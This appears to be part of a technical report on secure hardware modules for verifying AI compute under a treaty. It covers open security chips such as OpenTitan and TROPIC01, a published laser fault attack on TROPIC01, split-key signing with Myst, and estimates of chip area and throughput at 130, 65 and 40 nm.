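In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its AI models had traced the curves' seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result. This makes a hidden weakness much less likely, because whoever generated the seeds had far fewer to pick from. If the clock counted seconds, a year would offer only about 32 million starting points, compared with 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds.

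Russia's algorithms have raised a similar question. In 2019 the cryptographer Léo Perrin found a mathematical structure in a table that Streebog and Kuznyechik share. The table's designers had described it as random. Perrin did not turn the structure into an attack.

States that need a new constant for a treaty can avoid the problem by generating it jointly. Each side picks a random number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, both sides reveal their numbers, and the constant is the hash of the two numbers together. Neither side can steer the result, and anyone can check it.

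### Certificates between rivals

Rivals could use the evaluation procedure even if they rejected each other's certificates. They could write a joint protection profile that treats both the host state and the manufacturer as possible attackers, which PP-0084 does not do. They could also keep the scoring tables but raise the pass mark, for example to 45, and give no points for secret design information or for the difficulty of obtaining samples. Perhaps no chip would reach that score, but they would at least know how much they had to rely on the enclosure and inspections.

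Each side would then send the module to its own laboratory, with full access to the design, and perhaps to one in a third country. A failed evaluation would be strong evidence because the laboratory could demonstrate the attack to everyone. A pass is harder to interpret because the other side might be hiding a flaw, so a state should give most weight to a pass from its own laboratory.

Even a thorough evaluation covers only the samples the laboratory received, so a hostile manufacturer could supply good samples and install altered chips. Site audits reduce this risk, but treaty partners would still need to compare installed modules with the approved design, as Petrie and Aarne suggest.

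The partners would also need rules for disclosing flaws. Roche told Infineon and the German and French cybersecurity agencies about EUCLEAK on 19 April 2024 and published it on 3 September. Such a delay gives a manufacturer time to prepare a fix. Under a treaty, however, one government could know how to forge reports for more than four months before the other learned of the flaw, so both would have to be warned on the same day.

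## Open chips and modules that combine several makers' chips

Most card chips and TPMs are secret designs from a single company, which a rival state could hardly accept. To get around this, some engineers publish a chip's design so that anyone can check it, and others split a key between chips from different makers so that no single maker can steal it. Both approaches have produced working hardware, and one hardware wallet on sale combines them.

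### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is a project to design a security chip in public. Google started it in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, and several other partners. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the engineers froze the design of the first chip, Earl Grey, in June 2023 and sent it for manufacture that November. Nuvoton began production in February 2025. Google reported in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that its data centres would get it later that year.

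The project took six or seven years to reach production. A treaty module could reuse much of that work, because the licence lets anyone manufacture the design.

OpenTitan's data sheet lists a 100 MHz clock for Earl Grey, two to five times as fast as a typical card's. The chip has 1 MB of embedded flash, 128 KB of working memory, and dedicated circuits for AES, SHA-2, SHA-3 and the arithmetic used in signatures. It has duplicated processors, an irregular clock and dummy instructions to protect against fault injection. Closed card chips have similar defences, but an outsider can read how those in Earl Grey work.

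Earl Grey also supports a standard way for a device to attest its own firmware. At start-up it derives a key *K* from a built-in secret *S* and the hash of the firmware:

*K = F(S, H(firmware))*

Altered firmware gets a different key, so it cannot sign as the approved version. A buyer can also take control of firmware updates from the manufacturer. Neither state in a treaty would want the other to control updates alone, so the start-up code would have to require signatures from both.

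The chip's certification is unfinished. Antmicro (2026), a software company that works with Nuvoton, says the targets are FIPS 140-3 level 1 overall, with level 3 for physical security, and Common Criteria certification under the PP-0084 profile for card chips.

The one independent laboratory evaluation of OpenTitan, Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, describes side-channel and laser attacks on engineering samples and production chips. The German laboratory tested the processor, memory, encryption circuits and arithmetic unit, and found its targets by the faint light that working transistors emit. lowRISC supplied special firmware for the tests. The tests are public, so a treaty partner could repeat them in its own laboratory. However, Fraunhofer AISEC's account gives no measurements or list of weaknesses, so it does not show how well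 the chip resisted the attacks.

### The node of an open chip

Earl Grey's process node is unpublished. The data sheet does not give it, and All About Circuits' *OpenTitan Partners Release First Open-Source Chip to Commercial Market* noted that the partners had not released every specification. The embedded flash suggests a node of 28 nm or larger, since embedded flash is hard to build on smaller nodes. That range is too broad for Earl Grey to count as evidence for a particular mature node.

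Its successor, Earl Grey 2, will use a different node. lowRISC (2026) announced the chip in July 2026, and its main addition is support for ML-DSA and ML-KEM with protection against side-channel attacks. Those algorithms need more memory. According to OpenTitan's data sheet for the new chip, the rewritable memory doubles to 2 MB, the ROM grows from 32 to 192 KB, and the clock rises to about 150 MHz. lowRISC expects to keep the chip a similar size by changing node and making the code and circuits more compact. The designers replaced both flash and fuses with resistive memory so that the chip can be made on recent processes. lowRISC has not named the new node either.

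The most mature open design is therefore moving away from embedded flash, and probably from older nodes. Treaty partners wanting a 40 nm version could start from the first Earl Grey, and lowRISC sells help adapting the design to other nodes and factories. They might have to commission their own production run in any case, because Nuvoton's chips are not on the open market.

Neither version could handle a data centre's traffic. Earl Grey 2's fastest connection carries four bits at a time at 48 MHz, or about 0.2 Gbit/s, while a 100-gigabyte-per-second server connection carries 800 Gbit/s.

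Publishing a design also resolves only some of a rival's doubts. Bellemare separates a buyer's assumptions: the design is secure, the factory built that design, nobody copied the root key during manufacture, and nobody can extract it afterwards. Outsiders can look for flaws in a public design, but they cannot learn from it what the factory made or who saw the key.

### The laser attack on TROPIC01

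TROPIC01 is a secure element from Tropic Square, a company in Prague. Tropic Square's *TROPIC01A Cryptographic Coprocessor and Secure Storage IC* (2025) lists the architecture, digital circuits, test modes and firmware as open to the public. The layout, memory blocks, random number generator and physical unclonable function (PUF) are secret because the suppliers and the factory require non-disclosure agreements. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reports that the laser detectors and the main processor's start-up code are also closed. The chip's process node is unconfirmed.

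Charles Christen and Leo Benito of Ledger Donjon wanted to make the chip run firmware that Tropic Square had not signed. They started work on 23 December 2025 and first broke the chip about five weeks later, on 26 January 2026.

1. They read the published code for the coprocessor that checks signatures. At the end of the check, a single comparison decides the result. The firmware that creates signatures makes a similar comparison twice, as a protection against faults, but the start-up code makes it only once.
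2. They opened samples from the back and switched off the laser detectors, which Tropic Square had left possible on those samples. They then fired at one point after another while the chip checked a valid signature. Where the check failed and everything else kept running, they had hit the coprocessor.
3. They sent altered firmware with an invalid signature and fired one pulse during the last ten microseconds of the check. The chip accepted the firmware.
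4. The chip checks the signature again whenever it starts, so they used the same fault a second time. The chip then ran their code and returned the word "HACK" in its identification number.

On a fresh sample with the detectors on, the laser could still inject faults at some of the positions without setting off an alarm. With the chip open and the laser set up, the two faults together took about an hour on average.

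All production chips have the flaw, according to Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026). An attacker's firmware can read the user's data and the private elliptic-curve keys. The attacker has to repeat the second fault after every restart, which limits what a thief can do with a tampered chip. That requirement would hardly hinder a host state, because it would need to run its own firmware only once to copy a signing key.

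One part of the chip, a circuit called MAC-and-Destroy, seemed secure at first. It releases a stored secret only in response to the right input and allows a limited number of attempts. The main processor has no direct access to the circuit's keys or memory. Christen and Benito spent a month trying to get past it from their own firmware and failed. Tropic Square then examined it more closely and found a way past it. Tropic Square told Ledger Donjon that an attack existed but not what it was, and Ledger Donjon then tried again and found its own.

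Negative results can mislead. In this case, a skilled team failed for a month, which looked like good evidence that the circuit was secure until the team learned that there was something to find.

Tropic Square could not repair the chips already in use, because the faulty check is in ROM. It suggested switching off maintenance mode, the state in which the chip accepts new firmware. Ledger Donjon bypassed this with a third fault, which made the chip reject valid firmware at start-up and fall back into maintenance mode. This worked almost 90% of the time, and the whole attack still took less than an hour. Tropic Square expects to have a corrected chip by late 2026 and will withhold the details of the MAC-and-Destroy flaw until spring 2027.

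Every secure chip has some start-up code that nobody can change, because otherwise an attacker could replace the code that does the checking. This start-up code deserves the most testing before anyone pays for masks.

### Who gained from the open design

The published code clearly helped Ledger Donjon's Christen and Benito by narrowing their search to the last few microseconds of the check. Without it, they might have had to search the whole check. But secrecy doesn't seem to delay attackers much, since Hériveaux broke the closed ATECC508A in less than a month without seeing its firmware. The secret parts of TROPIC01, including the laser detectors, did not stop Ledger Donjon either. Its samples had detectors that could be switched off, which may have helped as much as the code did.

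Openness helped the defenders mostly after the attack, because Ledger Donjon could identify and publish the exact lines at fault. Makers of closed chips can prevent such disclosure. Trezor, which makes hardware wallets, says in its *TROPIC01 chip vulnerability disclosure* that it tested a widely used secure element in 2019 and found that it fell short of Trezor's standards, but a non-disclosure agreement kept the company from telling anyone what was wrong. Trezor advertises its use of an open chip, so it has an interest in telling this story.

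But the single comparison was in public code, and the chip still went into production with it. Publication helps only if someone with the right skills reads the code in time, and treaty partners would have to pay for that review.

Andrew Huang, a hardware designer who writes at Bunnie Studios, makes the best case for secrecy. Huang argues that secrecy works for military equipment because delaying the enemy even briefly is valuable, the army controls who gets the hardware, and the device can destroy its secrets when someone opens it. A treaty module might meet all three conditions, but the host state's laboratories would have the drawings either way, so publishing them would mainly help everyone else look for flaws.

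### Open chips at 130 nm and 22 nm

The public can read a description of the logic in TROPIC01 and Earl Grey. Inspectors who photograph a chip also need its layout, the exact shapes on every layer, and factories usually keep the information needed to produce it confidential. But some factories have published the design kits for their older 130 nm processes, so a designer who uses them can release everything down to the transistors.

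The German project HEP came close to doing this for a security chip. In *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS*, Henkes, Reith and colleagues describe a small HSM chip that they designed largely with free software and had made at IHP, a research institute in Frankfurt an der Oder with its own 130 nm production line. OpenROAD's *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain* reports three designs sent for manufacture in 2023, two of which had produced working chips. A working chip took about a year and a half.

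The first chip is 11.5 mm², of which 256 KB of working memory takes up 10.2 mm². That is 25 KB per square millimetre, the same as the earlier estimate for 130 nm. The processor and its extensions take up 1.3 mm², or 2.9 mm² in the second version, which has a masked AES circuit and more connections.

HEP's chip has a target clock of only 25 MHz, an eighth of what Guo and colleagues reached at 130 nm, because a software bug forced the team to switch off the tool that adjusts gate sizes for speed. At that clock, a P-256 signature would take 26 milliseconds, based on the earlier count of 650,000 cycles, plus software overhead. Henkes and colleagues give no encryption speed, but the AES circuit in the first chip handles one byte at a time, which typically takes about 200 cycles per block, so it should reach about 16 Mbit/s. These speeds are weak evidence of what the node can do, since the team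 did not try to optimise speed.

More importantly, the chip has no memory that survives a loss of power and no trustworthy random number generator, because the team found no suitable open designs for either. It therefore cannot keep a private key or safely create one, and it has to load its firmware from outside every time it starts. The team also used IHP's confidential design kit and some commercial software, including for the final checks that the layout follows the factory's rules and matches the circuit.

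Openness did bring some benefits. The team found and fixed several bugs by checking the processor mathematically. A new program, EASIMask, masks circuits automatically about as well as designers do by hand. The team tested the masked AES on an FPGA and planned to repeat the tests on the finished chips.

HEP's researchers also studied scan chains, which connect a chip's registers so the factory can read them and find defects. A scan chain could help inspectors compare a treaty module's chip with its design, but it would also make the module easier to attack. Working on another IHP chip and an FPGA, the researchers located the registers optically and could read secrets from them even with the test mode disabled.

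Other open projects have chosen 22 nm. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) adapts Earl Grey for use inside a larger chip at that node. Huang advised Cramium, a start-up that planned a partly open 22 nm secure element. Cramium intended to publish the cryptographic circuits and one of the chip's two processors, but not the other processor, the wiring between the blocks or the layout.

Huang preferred a fully open process in principle but used 22 nm because transistors are cheapest at 22 to 28 nm and because the open services at 90 to 180 nm allowed only a chip too small to hold enough memory for a secure element's software. In a discussion under the post, Huang compared a hypothetical $200 chip, fully checkable and made on an old node, with a mostly checkable $5 chip at 22 nm, and concluded that almost nobody would pay the difference.

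Treaty partners would have different priorities. The difference on 1,000 modules is $195,000. Huang put the cost of getting Cramium's chip into production at more than $20 million, and a reader in the same discussion estimated that a set of 180 nm masks would cost less than $90,000. Design work would cost far more than the masks at any node, but the older node is probably still cheaper for small numbers of chips. Huang also considered older processes too slow for post-quantum cryptography. That may be true of software on a small processor, but dedicated circuits are fast enough even at 130 nm.

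| Chip | Node | Clock | Status | Closed parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | Unpublished | 100 MHz | In Chromebooks since March 2026 | At least the process node |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 | Unpublished | About 150 MHz (target) | In development | At least the process node |
| TROPIC01 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | On sale, with a corrected version due in late 2026 | Layout, analogue circuits, laser detectors, main start-up code |
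| HEP | 130 nm | 25 MHz (target) | Working test chips | Factory design kit, some design software |
| Cramium | 22 nm | Unconfirmed | Planned when Huang wrote | Layout, internal wiring, one processor |

No chip in the table is both open down to the transistors and able to store a key.

### Myst: one key split between three cards

If the parties cannot be sure of any one chip, they can split the key so that no chip holds all of it. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues built Myst, a device with 120 smart cards in 40 groups of three (*A Touch of Evil*, 2017). Each group has one card from each of three manufacturers, and an attacker who controls two of the cards still cannot work out the group's key.

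To create a key, each card *i* generates a secret number *xᵢ* and calculates *Yᵢ = xᵢ·G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The group's public key is the sum *Y = Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃*. The matching private key is *x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃*, which no card ever holds.

If the cards simply revealed their *Yᵢ* one after another, a malicious third card could wait for the other two and then announce *Y₃ = z·G − Y₁ − Y₂*. The sum would be *z·G*, and the card's maker, who knows *z*, would have the whole private key. The cards prevent this by exchanging hashes of their *Yᵢ* before revealing any of them. Two states could do the same when they jointly generate a constant.

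Signing uses a scheme called Schnorr, which works well with split keys because it only adds and multiplies. Each card picks a one-time secret *rᵢ* and sends *Rᵢ = rᵢ·G*. The computer that wants the signature adds these up to get *R* and sends it to the cards with the hash of the message *m* and a counter *j*. Every card then calculates

*e = H(R ‖ H(m) ‖ j)*

*sᵢ = rᵢ − xᵢ·e mod n*

The computer adds the three results to get *s*, and the signature is the pair *(s, e)*. Anyone can verify it by checking that *s·G + e·Y* equals *R*.

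For example, let *n* be 101, the key shares 3, 5 and 9, the one-time secrets 20, 31 and 40, and *e* = 4. The cards return 20 − 12 = 8, 31 − 20 = 11 and 40 − 36 = 4, which add up to 23. A single card with the whole key, 17, and the combined secret, 91, would also return 91 − 68 = 23.

A card must never use the same *rᵢ* twice, because the difference between the two results would reveal the card's share. Myst's cards therefore do not sign for a counter value they have already used.

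A group takes about 517 milliseconds to sign, however many cards it has, because the cards work in parallel. With all 40 groups running, Myst makes 77 signatures or 315 decryptions a second. Signing is slow because the cards' standard software interface did not provide all the arithmetic the scheme needs, so their general-purpose processors had to do some of it. Even so, one group of three could sign a treaty module's report every second.

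The signing scheme needs replacing. Mavroudis and colleagues proved it secure only for a small, fixed number of signatures. Cryptographers have since broken similar schemes by opening hundreds of signing requests at once and combining the answers. Newer schemes such as FROST and MuSig2 prevent this attack and split the key in much the same way as the original scheme.

### When the formula holds

Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the security of a group of *k* chips as

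*Pr[secure] = 1 − Pr[error]ᵏ*

An error here is anything that exposes a chip's share, whether a deliberate back door or a mistake. If each chip has a 5% chance of an error, a single chip has a 95% chance of being secure. Three chips together have a 99.99% chance (1 − 0.05³).

The formula is valid only if the errors are independent, and flaws in secure chips often are not. The EUCLEAK attack worked on a YubiKey and a Feitian card, which both use the same Infineon library. If there is a 1% chance that all the chips share a flaw, the chance that the group is secure cannot exceed 99%, even with a hundred chips. Myst's cards also all run the same program, and Mavroudis and colleagues assume that whoever writes it and sets up the device is honest. The cards' certificates do not cover that program, so a treaty partner should disagree with their argument that Myst needs no new certification because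 the cards are already certified.

Rival states could avoid some of the guesswork about back doors by each contributing a chip to the module, since a state knows whether it put a back door in its own chip. This protects both sides against a dishonest manufacturer. It protects less against tampering, because the host state could design its own chip to reveal its share and would then have to break only the inspectors' chip. With a third chip from a neutral country, the host would have to break two chips, which probably have different weaknesses.

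The drawback is that any one chip can stop the module from signing. The parties could instead let any two of the three chips sign, an option Mavroudis and colleagues describe. The module would then still work if one chip failed, but the host state would again need to compromise only one chip besides its own.

The Trezor Safe 7, a wallet already on sale, shows the benefit of combining chips from different makers. It protects its PIN with secrets in three chips: a TROPIC01, an Infineon Optiga and an STMicroelectronics processor. Ledger Donjon broke the TROPIC01, which let an attacker get one of the three secrets, but the attacker would still have to break both other chips. Trezor (2026) acknowledged that no firmware update could fix the fault but told owners they did not need to do anything. This is the maker's judgement of its own product, though it follows from the design if the other two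 chips are secure.

Splitting a key does not ensure that the signed data is true. Myst's cards check that a request comes from an authorised computer and then sign whatever hash they receive. Three uncompromised chips connected to one doctored power sensor would sign a false reading. Each side could connect its own sensor to its own chip, and the chips could be programmed to sign only if the readings agreed to within, say, 2%. But if the host state ran a second power cable around both sensors, both would give the same wrong figure, and only an inspection of the building could reveal the extra cable.

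## Estimating what a verification module could do at 130, 65 and 40 nm

A chip like the one in a bank card is fast enough to sign usage reports for a server of eight accelerators. Hashing and encrypting a 10 Gbit/s data stream takes a purpose-built chip, which would cover about 30 mm² at 130 nm or 3 mm² at 40 nm, not counting added protections. No single module at these nodes could process all the data that crosses an accelerator's own links.

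These estimates use the circuit speeds and densities given earlier. Where nobody has published a suitable measurement, they use planning assumptions, stated in the text so that readers can change them and redo the arithmetic.

### Signing reports for one server

Suppose the module measures the power draw of each of eight accelerators 100 times a second and stores each reading in two bytes. Every minute it signs one report per accelerator and answers one attestation request per accelerator. That is 16 signatures a minute, plus the hashing of

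*8 × 100 × 2 × 60 = 96,000 bytes*

NXP's 40 nm card chip takes 33 milliseconds per P-256 signature and hashes about 30 kilobytes a second. It would spend 0.5 seconds of each minute signing and 3.2 seconds hashing, or 6% of its time. The 90 nm card would need 4.3 seconds per minute. There is no measured card speed for 130 nm, but a signature requiring 650,000 clock cycles would take 65 milliseconds even at 10 MHz.

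Hashing speed would limit the card first. If the card only hashed between signatures, it could keep up with about 1,850 readings a second from each accelerator. A treaty that used fine detail in the power signal to recognise workloads might need more readings per second, and the module would then need a dedicated hash circuit.

The card also has time for post-quantum signatures. Hashing leaves almost 57 seconds of each minute free, so each of the 16 signatures could take up to 3.5 seconds. No timing is available for ML-DSA on a card chip, but the 40 nm research chip signed with its predecessor in 7 milliseconds, and an old Infineon card chip took about a tenth of a second per operation with a related scheme. Even at one second each, the 16 signatures would use only 27% of the card's time.

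The time per signature varies because ML-DSA discards unsuitable results and tries again. ML-DSA-65 needs about five attempts on average, but roughly one signature in 80 needs more than 20. Inspectors should therefore not treat one slow signature as a sign of tampering.

ML-DSA-65 signatures also take up more space. At sixteen a minute, they add up to 28 GB a year for each server, compared with about 0.5 GB for P-256. Combining the eight reports under one signature would reduce this to nine signatures a minute and about 16 GB a year. SLH-DSA is too slow for a card, at almost three minutes per signature.

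The module could wear out its flash memory. If it numbers every signed message, so that the host state cannot drop one unnoticed, it has to update a permanent counter about 8.4 million times a year. If a flash cell survives 100,000 writes, these updates would wear out 420 memory locations over five years, so the firmware has to spread the writes around. A card chip has enough flash for this, but its standard software might keep rewriting the same location.

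Area is not an obstacle at any of the three nodes. Ansari describes a proposal to check signed licences using small blocks on an AI chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. At four transistors per gate, one block would take up 0.08 mm² at 130 nm.

### Hashing and encrypting 10 Gbit/s

How much of a data centre 10 Gbit/s covers depends on where the module sits. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the outside traffic of a unit of 256 H100 accelerators that generates text for customers. The unit produces about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, and each one leaves in a formatted message of about 250 bytes:

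*385,000 × 250 × 8 ≈ 0.77 Gbit/s*

At that rate, one 10 Gbit/s module could cover 13 units, or about 3,300 accelerators.

At 10 Gbit/s, the module can only sample the traffic between accelerators, because a 100-gigabyte-per-second server connection carries 80 times as much. For outside traffic, the module can keep just the hashes, because the host state can store the original data. Cankaya considers storing all the traffic between accelerators infeasible, and the host state may not be able to recompute it exactly enough to match a hash. The sampled data itself may therefore have to be stored, which is why this module encrypts as well as hashes. The samples would fill a 1 TB drive in about 13 minutes and total 108 TB a day, so the parties would have to agree on how long to keep them.

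The estimate makes these assumptions:

- The clock runs at 150 MHz at 130 nm, 400 MHz at 65 nm and 500 MHz at 40 nm. The first two are well below the speeds measured on hash chips, to allow for heat and a low supply voltage. The third is a guess.
- SHA-256 takes 68 cycles per block, and the hash circuits have a quarter more capacity than the stream needs.
- One AES-GCM pipeline of 297,000 gates encrypts a block every cycle.
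- Post-quantum signing takes 106,000 gates, as on the 40 nm research chip. The processor, packet handling and control circuits take another 200,000.
- The module has 500 KB of working memory, about four times as much as OpenTitan's first chip.
- Each link lane carries 2.5 Gbit/s of useful data at 130 nm, 5 at 65 nm and 10 at 40 nm. A lane in each direction together takes up 0.8 mm² and uses 200 milliwatts at every node.

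At 130 nm, for example, one SHA-256 circuit hashes 512 × 150 million ÷ 68 = 1.13 Gbit/s. The module needs 12.5 Gbit/s of capacity, so it needs 12 circuits.

| | 130 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 circuits | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| AES-GCM pipelines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total gates | 860,000 | 730,000 | 700,000 |
| Logic area | 6.8 mm² | 1.4 mm² | 0.5 mm² |
| Memory area | 20 mm² | 4.2 mm² | 2.1 mm² |
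| Link lanes in each direction | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Link area | 3.2 mm² | 1.6 mm² | 0.8 mm² |
| **Chip area** | **30 mm²** | **7.2 mm²** | **3.4 mm²** |
| **Power** | **About 1.3 W** | **About 0.6 W** | **About 0.3 W** |

The power row gives the measured power of the hash circuits, scaled by speed and gate count, plus a rough allowance for the processor and memory. All three versions are small enough to manufacture, and they use little power compared with an accelerator. With SHA-3, the module would need only two hash circuits at 130 nm and one at 65 or 40 nm.

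If the module only listens, link capacity is its first limit. At 40 nm the AES-GCM pipeline could encrypt 64 Gbit/s, but the module's single lane carries only 10 Gbit/s. More hash circuits would add almost nothing to the chip, but each additional 10 Gbit/s needs another lane.

Cankaya and colleagues assume packets of about 200 bytes, so 10 Gbit/s is 6.25 million packets a second. At 150 MHz the module has 24 clock cycles for each packet, which is too few to handle it in software. Hashing every packet separately would also exceed the module's spare capacity. SHA-256 works in 64-byte blocks and adds at least nine bytes of padding, so hashing a 200-byte packet takes as much work as hashing 256 bytes, or 28% more. Hashing packets in groups of a few kilobytes avoids this problem.

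### Memory for a gateway that delays traffic

The host state could hide messages in the timing of its packets, so Cankaya and colleagues propose that a gateway at the edge of the data centre hold packets back and release them on a fixed schedule. Delaying 10 Gbit/s of traffic by 10 milliseconds takes 12.5 MB of memory. The gateway also rewrites packet headers, which takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection, or another 4 MB for 20,000 connections.

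The combined 16.5 MB would take up 660 mm² at 130 nm, 138 mm² at 65 nm and 69 mm² at 40 nm. The 130 nm figure is not far from the largest chip that lithography machines can print in one exposure, about 850 mm². On-chip memory therefore limits a gateway before links or logic do. The designers could instead put one or two ordinary memory chips inside the enclosure. These would provide enough capacity and keep up with 20 Gbit/s of reading and writing.

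A shorter delay would save memory but make hidden messages easier to send. The host state could signal by choosing how many packets to send in each time window. A 10-millisecond window holds up to 62,500 packets of 200 bytes, so the choice carries up to 16 bits:

*log₂(62,500) × 100 windows per second ≈ 1,600 bits per second*

With a 1-millisecond window, the buffer shrinks to 1.25 MB, but the hidden channel grows to about 12,600 bits a second. Cankaya and colleagues suggest closing most of this channel by fixing the number of packets per connection in each window. They think packet order could be a larger channel, and propose fixing that too.

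### All the traffic of an accelerator

The NVLink connections between H100 accelerators carry 900 gigabytes a second per chip (7,200 Gbit/s), according to Petrie and Aarne. That is 720 times what the module above can handle, and the shortfall is larger for newer accelerators with faster links. Enough AES-GCM and SHA-3 circuits for all of this traffic would take up about 37 mm² at 40 nm, so the cryptography would still fit on one chip, but the links would not. A module in the data path would need 720 lanes in each direction, using about 144 watts, and Broadcom's 40 nm switch chip could carry less than a tenth of the traffic. Ansari says it is an open question how much performance would suffer if all of a chip's traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

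Using 720 modules per accelerator would be impractical, so a module would have to sample the traffic or rely on a faster chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest attaching real authentication codes to a secret random selection of blocks and dummy codes to the rest, although this leaves the traffic unencrypted. Alternatively, an untrusted fast chip could hash everything, and the module could recompute the hashes of randomly chosen pieces. At 10 Gbit/s it could check about 305,000 pieces of 4,096 bytes a second, so if one hash in 100,000 were false, it would have a 95% chance of finding one within a second. But the module could not detect the deception if the fast chip hashed invented data and later supplied the same data for checking. To do that, it would have to read the link directly, and a 10 Gbit/s receiver cannot read even a short sample from a 100 Gbit/s optical lane. The inspectors would therefore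 need a fast receiver that they trust, even if all the hashing took place on a mature chip.

### Masking, duplication and a second set of algorithms

The 10 Gbit/s module described so far has no protection against side-channel attacks or faults. Its hash circuits can stay unmasked, but its encryption and signing circuits need masking, because a host state that extracted their keys could replace the stored samples or forge reports. The estimate below assumes that masking triples the gates in those two parts. It then doubles all the logic and memory so that the chip can detect faults by comparing the results of the two copies.

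The last step adds a second national set of algorithms. China's SM3 hash needs about as much circuitry as SHA-256. Its SM4 cipher has 32 rounds, each using four lookup tables on the data, so a full pipeline needs 128 tables. A full AES-128 pipeline needs 160, for 10 rounds of 16 tables, so the two should be similar in size. The estimate also assumes that the second signing circuit is as large as the first.

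| Chip area | 130 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic module | 30 mm² | 7.2 mm² | 3.4 mm² |
| With masked encryption and signing | 36 mm² | 8.8 mm² | 4.0 mm² |
| With duplicated logic and memory as well | 69 mm² | 16 mm² | 7.3 mm² |
| With a second set of algorithms as well | 93 mm² | 21 mm² | 9.3 mm² |

Even the largest version is feasible, since Intel sold 130 nm Pentium 4 processors of more than 130 mm² in the early 2000s. Including the full set of protections roughly triples the module's area, a smaller effect than the fourfold difference between 130 and 65 nm.

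Masking is the least certain input, because the table leaves out the circuits that supply its random bits. At 640 bits per AES round and ten rounds per block, encrypting 10 Gbit/s would use

*78 million blocks × 6,400 bits ≈ 500 Gbit/s*

of random data. No physical generator on such a chip would come close, so the module would have to stretch a short random seed into a long pseudorandom stream. If it used Keccak circuits for this, it would need 74 of them at 130 nm, covering 25 mm², or 28 at 65 nm, covering 2.5 mm². A lighter generator and careful reuse of random bits would reduce this greatly. The designers should still settle the question before they choose a node, since at 130 nm the random bits could cost more area than the masking itself.

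Duplication on one chip protects against faults but not against a dishonest manufacturer. To address dishonest manufacturers, Petrie and Aarne suggest using processors from three makers and taking a majority vote. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies a similar idea to the later checking stage, where several different trusted computers repeat the same calculation. Using chips from three makers would triple the module's silicon, power and links. Signed reports need no extra voting circuit, because each chip can sign separately and the inspectors can check that at least two agree. An encrypted stream is harder, because a component inside the module has to compare three outputs at 10 Gbit/s, and both sides have to trust that component.

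### How many modules a treaty would need

Baker and colleagues think that precise verification might take one sensor or network tap for every AI chip in a data centre, which means millions of devices. They cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Using one device per server rack would take far fewer devices but leave more room for undeclared work.

The table shows several placements at a site with 200,000 accelerators, assuming eight accelerators per server and eight servers per rack. The rack figure is an upper limit because some traffic stays inside the rack.

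| Where the traffic passes | Traffic at each point | Points at the site | 10 Gbit/s modules per point to process everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator links | 7,200 Gbit/s | 200,000 | 720 |
| Server network connection | 800 Gbit/s | 25,000 | 80 |
| Rack network connections | Up to 6,400 Gbit/s | 3,125 | Up to 640 |
| Outside traffic of a 256-accelerator unit | 0.77 Gbit/s | 782 | 1 |
| Outside traffic of the whole site | 600 Gbit/s | 1 | 60 |

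Mature-node modules are therefore practical at the edge of the site, where 60 of them could process all the traffic, but inside the site they could only sample traffic. Tapping the accelerators' links is also physically difficult, because many are copper cables within a rack. A passive splitter works on optical fibre but not on copper, so Cankaya expects a copper tap to need a modified switch or signal repeater, and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

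The edge estimate counts only text sent to customers. To be cautious, Cankaya multiplies it by 100, to 60,000 Gbit/s, and finds that about 150 mid-range FPGAs could parse and hash that much traffic. The FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the cost of a comparable data centre. Those FPGAs are made on a 16 nm process. The same job would take 6,000 modules running at 10 Gbit/s, so requiring mature nodes would mean protecting and inspecting about 40 times as many processing devices.

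A large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, so manufacturing would not be the bottleneck. At 130 nm, a 200 mm wafer holds about 290 of the fully protected 93 mm² chips. If 80% work, two million modules need about 8,600 wafers. At 40 nm, with 300 mm wafers and 90% of the chips working, two million modules need about 300 wafers.

Maintaining the modules would be much harder. If 2% of two million modules fail each year, inspectors would have to examine about 110 failed modules a day. With one module per rack, there would be 31,250 modules and about 12 failures a week. The simpler signing module therefore suits a one-per-accelerator scheme better than a network tap does, but even then the inspection work may limit how many devices a treaty can use.

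A treaty could also reduce the traffic instead of requiring a faster module. Scher and Thiergart propose letting small groups of accelerators, for example 128, communicate freely while limiting the bandwidth out of each group. The limit would leave enough bandwidth for generating text but too little for training across many groups. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI accelerators in which such limits distinguished training from text generation. It also cites a 2026 prototype by the engineering company Amodo that limits bandwidth at the level of a server tray.

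At Cankaya's traffic rates, a group of 128 would need about 0.4 Gbit/s for text. If the treaty allowed 1 Gbit/s, a single SHA-256 circuit at 130 nm could hash everything that left the group. If the group's only outside cable ran through the module, the module's slow link would enforce the limit. At 1 Gbit/s, sending the updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 27 minutes. Developers might get around this by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often, so the treaty's parties would have to review the limit as training methods changed.

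### Common errors in these estimates

Estimates that treat an existing product's speed as the limit of its process node can be far too low. Hashing a 10 Gbit/s stream would take about 42,000 chips at the speed of NXP's 40 nm card, but four dedicated circuits on the same node could do it in less than 0.1 mm². Estimates based on a single software implementation can be too low as well. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation of the gateway handled only 39 Mbit/s, while Google's production software processes 37 Gbit/s on a single ordinary server.

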